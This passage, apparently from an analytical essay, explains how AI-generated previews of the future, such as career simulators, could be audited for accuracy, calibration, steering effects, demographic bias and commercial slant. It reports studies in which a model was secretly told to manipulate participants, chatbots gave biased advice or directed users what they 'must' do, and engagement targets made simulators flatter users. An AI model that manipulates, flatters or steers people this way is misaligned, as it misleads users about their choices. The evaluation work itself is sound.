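where uᵢ(o) is how good outcome o is for person i. Suppose that closing a street to cars would be worth $400 a year to each of 3,000 people who live nearby, and would cost each of 10,000 commuters $150 a year in lost time. The residents would gain $1.2 million and the commuters would lose $1.5 million. A picture of the finished street shows the people who gain, because the commuters are now somewhere else. If the residents gained $600 each, the total would favour closing the street, but the picture would be the same. Many people would also want to know whether the losers were poorer than the winners, which the sum ignores.

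A preview prompts viewers to imagine themselves in the scene, so they may pay less attention to everyone else. Most people in the streets experiment probably never use I-35 in Austin, so they would be judging a place where others live and work.

Public choices have an advantage over private ones, however, because opponents can show outcomes that supporters leave out. Drivers' groups can publish their own image of a future street, and journalists can question both sides' images, whereas nobody in a cosmetic surgeon's consulting room has an interest in showing the patient a bad result. This works only if the same people see both images, and even then the images don't amount to a forecast.

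Elections make previews especially hard to check. Biden withdrew in July 2024, so the second term in the film never took place. Even if it had, one term would have settled little. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the film-makers are right, and a banking crisis has a 20% chance under a candidate, or that their critics are right, and it has a 5% chance. If the candidate wins and no crisis follows, the probability that the film-makers were right falls only from 50% to 46%:

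(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46

If a crisis does follow, the probability rises to 80%, but nobody can find out whether the other candidate would have avoided it.

The effects of changing a street are somewhat easier to predict than those of a political choice. A city can close a street for six months and measure journey times, and dozens of cities have already tried similar schemes. Their combined records could support a forecast of traffic, trade and air quality, which no single picture can. A resemblance between the finished street and its picture would prove little, because the street could match the picture on a sunny Sunday and still have made most people's journeys worse.

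### The case that this is ordinary advocacy

Campaigners have long pictured the futures they want or fear. Architects draw new squares full of sunshine and strolling couples. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign broadcast "Daisy", which cuts from a little girl picking petals to a nuclear explosion. It implied that a vote for Barry Goldwater might end in annihilation. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes the advertisement as an apocalyptic fantasy that conveyed a recognisable argument about nuclear judgement. Voters know that an advertisement gives one side, and they expect the other side to answer.

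Another argument for pictures of change is fairness. Everyone can see the present street, but few people read the plans for its replacement. Without a picture, a good proposal may lose just because it is unfamiliar. Dubey and colleagues claim only that AI makes it easy to produce realistic, personalised pictures in large numbers, not that AI images are better than human-made ones for this purpose.

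AI images should be treated differently from earlier pictures of the future mainly because they are so easy to make. Every viewer of the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement saw the same film, so Goldwater's supporters could respond to it. A campaign could now send each household a picture of its own street, showing heavy traffic to one and a closed shop to another, and opponents couldn't respond to pictures they never saw. Realistic images and imitation news reports can also pass for evidence in a way that an architect's watercolour can't, particularly if viewers don't know how they were made.

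The defence is convincing for an openly partisan message that everyone can see. By that standard, "Beat Biden" was mostly ordinary advocacy. It named its sponsor, carried a faint notice, and repeated what the Washington Examiner calls familiar talking points. Its weakness was that it gave no argument connecting Biden to the disasters, which voters and opponents can point out.

The defence fails when a city council sends residents a picture of a redesigned street and asks for their views. The council is supposed to be helping them decide, and many will assume it has been fair. It should show the street on bad days as well as good ones, and give the expected costs and journey times beside the picture. A residents' group campaigning for the same scheme can reasonably leave it to opponents to show the street in a traffic jam.

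## How a preview could be audited

An audit of a preview must establish whether it is accurate and how it affects the people who see it. Suppose a company offers a career simulator to school-leavers. A user fills in a questionnaire and names two careers, such as nursing and teaching. For each career, the software makes 20 short films of her possible life five years later, and she can talk to her simulated future self in any of them. All figures for this simulator are invented.

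The simulator is much easier to audit because it shows 20 lives rather than one. If the user qualifies as a nurse in 14 of the 20 films, her implied chance of qualifying is 70%, and an auditor can compare that with what happens.

The auditor should choose which outcomes to check before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick only the ones that came out well. Here the outcomes are whether the user qualifies and how she rates her job from 0 to 100.

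### Accuracy

The first measure is the signed error, which is the previewed outcome minus the actual one. Its average over n users is

average error = (1/n) × Σ (previewᵢ − actualᵢ)

A positive average means that the previews were flattering. The second measure is coverage, the share of users whose actual outcome fell within the range they saw:

coverage = (number of users with lowᵢ ≤ actualᵢ ≤ highᵢ) / n

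Suppose the person in each of the 20 films also rates her job. The auditor takes the middle rating as the preview's prediction and leaves out the two highest and two lowest ratings to get the range. The range contains the other 16 ratings, so it should contain the real outcome about 80% of the time.

| User | Previewed rating | Range shown | Actual rating | Signed error | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
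| 1 | 80 | 70–90 | 72 | +8 | Yes |
| 2 | 75 | 65–85 | 60 | +15 | No |
| 3 | 85 | 75–95 | 88 | −3 | Yes |
| 4 | 78 | 68–88 | 50 | +28 | No |
| 5 | 82 | 72–92 | 80 | +2 | Yes |

The average error is +10 and the coverage is 60%, so these previews were too optimistic and their ranges were too narrow. Five users are far too few for a real audit. With 400 users, a simulator whose true coverage was 80% would usually have a measured coverage between 76% and 84%.

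A developer could ensure that every outcome falls within the predicted range by showing every user a range from 0 to 100, so the auditor should also report how wide the ranges are. Job ratings have a further weakness that records of whether a user qualified do not, because remembering a cheerful film may change how she rates her job.

Calibration is the third measure. The auditor groups users by the chance that their films implied, then counts how many in each group qualified.

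| Films in which the user qualifies | Users | Users who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |
| 14 of 20 (70%) | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| 18 of 20 (90%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The calibration error averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |impliedₖ − observedₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of users in group k and N is the total. The result is (100 × 15 + 200 × 15 + 100 × 10) / 400, or about 14 percentage points. Every group did worse than its films implied.

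Of the 400 users, 225 (56%) qualified. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a simulator that gave everyone a 56% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show any user whether her chances were better than average. The AUC measures how well a simulator separates users in this way. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who qualified had received a higher figure than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the AUC is 0.67, even though all the implied chances are too high.

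With all these measures, the auditor learns how nursing turned out only for people who chose it, and they may have been better suited to it than those who chose teaching. When an oversubscribed course admits applicants by lottery, researchers can compare the winners with similar people who lost, but this isn't possible for most careers.

### A system that researchers can check

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a medical system that illustrates these checks in practice. It generates possible futures as sequences of diagnoses. The researchers trained it on the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It works much like a language model, but it predicts the next disease and when it will occur instead of the next fragment of text.

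The input is a person's past diagnoses and her age at each, along with her sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. From these, the model estimates a current rate λ for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. If Λ is the sum of all the rates, then

chance of no event within time t = e^(−Λt)

chance that the next event is j = λⱼ / Λ

The software draws a waiting time and an event at random according to these chances, adds the event to the person's history, recalculates all the rates and repeats. Suppose only three events were possible, with yearly rates of 0.02 for diabetes, 0.01 for a stroke and 0.01 for death. The person would have an 82% chance of having none of them in the next five years, and a 50% chance that the next event would be diabetes.

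To test these futures, the researchers gave the model the histories up to age 60 of more than 63,000 participants whose records they had kept out of the training data. The model generated one possible continuation for each person. Across the whole group, the generated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. The results were much weaker for individuals. About 17% of the generated diagnoses were correct in the first year, and fewer than 14% were correct 20 years later. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time.

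A large collection of generated lives can be accurate overall even though most of the details in any one of them are wrong. If a company turned one of Delphi-2M's histories into a film of the patient's old age, she would never get most of the illnesses it showed.

Shmatko and colleagues tested calibration in the British data by comparing predicted rates with actual cases in five-year age brackets, and the two matched closely. They also used records up to mid-2020 to predict diagnoses between July 2021 and July 2022, and the model's average AUC was 0.69.

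The researchers then applied the model, without retraining it, to 1.93 million people in Denmark, where the average AUC was 0.67. The model ranks Danes by risk nearly as well as it ranks Britons, but its percentages could still be wrong for Danes, because doubling every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged. Before giving Danish patients percentages, someone should compare the predicted rates with Danish case numbers too.

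The model also has known biases. UK Biobank's volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. They joined when they were about 40 to 70, so the data contain nobody who died young and few records of people over 80. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicts rates about ten times as high for people who already have another hospital record. Part of that gap may be real, but part arises because the study had no hospital data for some participants. A career simulator trained on online CVs could have a similar problem, because people who leave a profession may stop updating theirs.

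Shmatko and colleagues also warn against reading the model's patterns as causes that people could act on to change their future health. This limitation matters more for someone making a choice. The model may correctly predict that heavy drinkers will have more disease, but that doesn't show how much a particular drinker would gain by stopping, and the drinker's choice depends on that gain.

### Why a thirty-year story is different

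The future selves in the life-paths trial described lives thirty years ahead, so nobody can fully check those stories until the mid-2050s. By then the software will be obsolete, and some of the careers may no longer exist.

An auditor might test the simulator on the past by entering the details of people who chose a career in the 1990s and comparing the generated stories with their lives since. But the language model was trained on text written after those choices, so it already contains information about which industries grew or collapsed. Also, few people have a record of what they hoped for at 20. Even if the stories matched perfectly, that would be weak evidence that the simulator can predict the next thirty years.

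Shorter forecasts are more practical. In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey and Brunborg (2024) predicted a worker's next job from her previous ones. They rewrote survey records as CV-like text and fine-tuned language models on it, which produced more accurate predictions than all earlier models. A developer could use such a model to generate one job after another, as Delphi-2M does with diseases, and an auditor could compare the results with real careers in the survey. This would test whether the sequence of jobs was realistic, but not whether people enjoyed the jobs.

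A simulator could base the first few years of a preview on records and clearly mark everything after that as fiction. An auditor would then check only the part presented as evidence.

### Influence

Even an accurate simulator can push people towards one option by showing only that option. To measure this, the auditor recruits users who are undecided between nursing and teaching and randomly assigns them to four groups. The first group sees only the nursing films, the second sees only the teaching films, the third sees both sets, and the fourth reads the facts from both sets in plain text. In this example, half of each group leaned towards nursing at the start.

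| Group | Choose nursing afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nursing films only | 62% |
| Teaching films only | 44% |
| Both sets of films | 53% |
| Same facts in plain text | 45% |

Three subtractions separate the effects:

effect of the facts = text group afterwards − text group before = 45 − 50 = −5 points

effect added by the films = both sets − text = 53 − 45 = +8 points

effect of choosing which films to show = nursing only − teaching only = 62 − 44 = +18 points

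Reading the facts made users slightly less likely to choose nursing, perhaps because they learned how many trainees drop out. But people who watched films containing the same facts chose nursing more often than people who read the text. Whoever decides which films a user sees can shift the result by 18 points.

People may change their minds just because they answer the same question twice, so a fifth group that gets no information would make the first result more reliable. The 18 points combine the effect of the films with the effect of hearing facts about only one career. Two more text groups, one for each career, would separate the two effects.

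The 8 points added by the films aren't necessarily bad. To find out, the auditor should ask every user how many of 100 similar people who start nursing will qualify, and how much she would enjoy an ordinary week as a nurse. Suppose the true number is 56. If people who read the text guess 58 on average and people who saw the films guess 71, the films have made viewers overestimate the chances of qualifying. If both groups guess about 56, but the viewers predict more accurately how much they would enjoy a night shift, the films have helped. Some users could work a trial shift to check these predictions.

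Such a trial has to be fairly large. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, at the usual two-sided 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a shift from 50% to 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group and 1,540 in all. Detecting a shift half as large would take about four times as many people.

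The life-paths trial had about 38 people per group, which gives only about a 14% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%. For an 80% chance, the shift would have to be from 50% to about 79%. A company that ran a trial this small could truthfully report that it found no significant steering, even if its simulator steered one user in ten.

The auditor should also measure what people choose rather than what they think of the simulator. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a real donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it did give more facts and reasons. But donation decisions didn't differ between the groups.

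### Changing one fact about the user

A simulator can be accurate on average while offering different users very different futures. An auditor can test for this without recruiting anyone, by submitting the same questionnaire twice and changing a single answer, such as family income. The measure is

gap = average result with one answer − average result with the other

Suppose the auditor submits 500 questionnaires, each in one version for a richer user and one for a poorer user, and asks the simulator to suggest careers. If 62% of the suggestions for richer users require a degree, compared with 48% for poorer users, the gap is 14 percentage points.

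Real chatbots show gaps of this kind. *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI* (Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang, 2026) is the source of the preliminary finding about richer and poorer people that Adrian Camilleri described to Science News. The researchers asked ChatGPT for advice on decisions such as whether to marry, have a child or get an education, and varied the social and economic background of both the person asking and the adviser ChatGPT was to play. The advice tended to support people on low incomes in the choices their group already makes, but to prompt people on high incomes to reconsider. Even when ChatGPT recommended the same choice to both, it gave different reasons.

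It is unclear which group gets the worse advice. People like having their plans confirmed, and the confirmation may be right. But if the point of asking a chatbot is to hear what like-minded friends leave out, as Camilleri suggested, it mainly benefits people who already have more options.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test of this kind. They gave six models descriptions of school pupils and had them answer as a school counsellor, choosing one of four options. Each description appeared without a label and with each of 14 labels, such as "low-income". When the models had almost no other information, "low-income" lowered the scores for plans after graduation by 0.59 points on a four-point scale, and "affluent" raised them by 0.39.

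Concrete facts made the gaps much smaller. For labels about social class, the average effect fell from 0.31 points when the model had only the label to 0.08 when it also had ordinary grades and attendance figures. An auditor should therefore test both sparse and detailed questionnaires. A company that demonstrated its simulator only with full profiles would miss the bias that affects users who skip most of the questions.

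Users can't easily find this bias themselves, because each sees only her own results. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for advice on negotiating a job offer, changing only the candidate's name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also prioritized remote work and parental leave more for women, and company shares and relocation help more for men, although the requests didn't mention family. A woman advised to ask for flexible hours may find the suggestion thoughtful. The equivalent in a career simulator would be films that show women working part-time more often than men, so the auditor should count such details as well as compare salaries.

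Changing only a label, such as the user's stated gender, can also understate how much real users' results differ, because people write about themselves differently. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing. GPT-5.2 advised men to put more of their savings into shares than it advised women to. The researchers then randomly added phrases such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't mention gender. They found that about a third of the gap came from the label and the rest from differences in what men and women had written. Labels for race made essentially no difference. An auditor who only changed labels would have missed most of the gender gap, so auditors should also compare the previews that real users receive.

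Forecasts can fairly differ between groups. If students from poorer families are more likely to drop out of a course, perhaps because they need paid work, a calibrated forecast will show it, and hiding it wouldn't help them. But a higher risk of dropping out doesn't justify leaving the course off their list. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that models recommended less prestigious universities to people described as lower-class, even though many universities offer scholarships. An auditor should therefore allow income to affect the chances shown when records support it, but check that income doesn't determine which options appear.

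Some biases favour a career rather than a type of user. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots tended to put artificial intelligence at or near the top of their recommendations in several fields, even when the request didn't mention it. A simulator that suggests a third option, as the one in the life-paths trial did, could have a similar bias. The auditor should count how often each career appears as the third option and ask the company to explain why the most common ones appear so often.

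### Payments and training targets

The auditor also needs to know who pays the company. She should ask for every contract under which it earns money when a user picks a particular career, course or employer, and for the instructions it gives the software. She can then compare the average error for options that bring in money with the average error for the rest:

commercial slant = average error for paying options − average error for other options

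If films about paying colleges are 14 points too optimistic and other films are 6 points too optimistic, the slant toward paying colleges is the difference, 8 points.

A simulator can be biased even without a sponsor, depending on what its developers train it to maximise. Suppose the software drafts ten possible lives for a user and shows her the one with the highest job rating, because users talk longer to happy future selves. If the drafts' ratings are right on average and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten will be about 15 points too high on average. Selecting the highest rating creates this bias even if nobody instructed the software to flatter. An auditor should therefore ask which measure the company uses to compare versions of the simulator. If it uses minutes of conversation, subscriptions or user ratings, it will tend to choose versions that flatter users.

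An auditor could run an experiment to measure how much damage a biased instruction could do. She could secretly instruct the simulator to favour the more suitable of two courses for some volunteers and the less suitable one for others. She could then compare how many in each group chose the less suitable course. She would have to explain the experiment to the volunteers before they made any real decision.

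### What happens afterwards

A choice made right after a preview is weak evidence that the preview helped, so the auditor should contact the same users later. Four measures are useful, but each can mislead.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Share of factual questions answered correctly | People can know the facts and still choose by the film they liked |
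| Stability | Share who make the same choice six weeks later | A mistaken belief can be stable too |
| Follow-through | Share who apply for or start the course | People can follow bad advice faithfully |
| Regret | Average score on a regret questionnaire after a year or more | People make the best of poor choices and never see the alternative |

Knowledge questions should include some with discouraging answers and some with encouraging ones. The dementia video trial lacked this mix, so a gloomy impression could raise a participant's score.

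*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows why measuring whether people follow advice requires a comparison group. In this trial, run by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. The 16-point difference is a better measure than the 76% alone of how much more people act on personal advice from AI.

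Following the advice didn't seem to make people better off. By the follow-up, those who had discussed personal issues with a chatbot showed no lasting gain in well-being over those who had discussed hobbies. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had their personal details (78% compared with 74%). A company could present that increase as proof that personalised previews work, though it shows only that people followed the advice more often.

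These answers were also people's own reports of what they had done. Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) treats what people say they would do in an online experiment as a likely upper limit on what they really do. Instead of relying on such reports, a career audit can check, with users' permission, who enrolled and who left within the first year. But some people leave a course that suited them because they run out of money, and others stay in one they dislike because leaving is expensive.

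Some combinations of measures are informative, though no single measure is enough. If people who watch the films know less about the career than people who read the text, and are more likely to apply and more likely to drop out, the films have probably misled them. If viewers know as much as readers but are less likely to apply or drop out, the films have probably put off people whom the career wouldn't have suited.

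### Existing tests for manipulation

AI companies already test their models for some kinds of harmful influence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company monitors, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has persuasion and manipulation as one of its seven areas of risk.

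*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the audit described here. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. They also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion by giving up or risking part of a bonus payment.

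The model was most persuasive on investments, where both versions did better than the cards at reversing people's preferences and getting them to invest their bonus. It was least persuasive on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards on one measure. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A simulator that passes an audit for British students choosing a course may therefore need a separate audit for Indian students, or for people choosing an operation.

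In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its messages when told to, and in 8.8% when not told to, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. People who saw appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds than people who didn't. Auditors therefore can't replace a randomised trial with a count of suspicious phrases in a simulator's conversations, because a simulated future self that never applies pressure could still have a large effect.

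The study can't be applied directly to previews because it used only text. It also measured whether people moved toward the model's position, not whether they ended up with accurate beliefs or a choice that suited them. The cards and the conversations contained different facts, so some of the difference may come from what people learned. Adding a group that reads the same facts in plain text would fix this.

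*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measures only whether a model will argue for harmful positions. Recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This is a sensible test for propaganda, but a career simulator would pass it easily, because telling a student that she will be a happy nurse is not extreme.

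### Who could run an audit

Different parts of the audit need different data, so no single organisation is in the best position to do all of it.

Outside researchers would need only access to the simulator to change users' details and compare the results. They could also run the randomised trial, which would cost about $23,000 for 1,540 people at $15 each. A university department or consumer group could afford that. Designing a trial from scratch is harder, but Google DeepMind (2026) has promised to publish all the materials needed to repeat its studies with human participants. Researchers could adapt these by adding films and a plain-text group.

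Checking a preview's accuracy requires records of what happened to people. Colleges record who graduated, and tax authorities record earnings. Denmark's health registers are a good model because every resident has a personal number that lets researchers link records from different sources. A statistics office with similar records on education and work could calculate the previews' average error and calibration for thousands of consenting users and give the auditor only the totals. It should try to include people who emigrated or stopped working, or the previews will look more accurate than they are.

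Only the company has the payment contracts, the instructions and the logs of real conversations. The logs can reveal problems that a short trial would miss. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* describes real chatbot conversations in which the AI repeatedly told people what they "should" and "must" do about dating, spending, careers and the like. Some of these conversations ran to more than 200 exchanges, and users often replied with phrases such as "I'll do it". A trial in which people talk to a future self for seven minutes can't show whether some of them will come to ask its permission for everything. Because the logs are very personal, an auditor could count such patterns on the company's computers without taking copies.

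A company has an interest in passing the audit, so it shouldn't choose which users or outcomes count. It could still do much of the audit itself if it published its plan in advance and let an outsider repeat a randomly chosen part of the analysis.

The company will also keep changing the software. Researchers can repeat the test with altered questionnaires within a day of an update, and the randomised trial within a few weeks. Records of who qualified take five years to arrive, so they will always describe an old version. If that version was ten points too optimistic, the company should have to show what it has changed since. Until new records arrive, it could display the old error next to the films.
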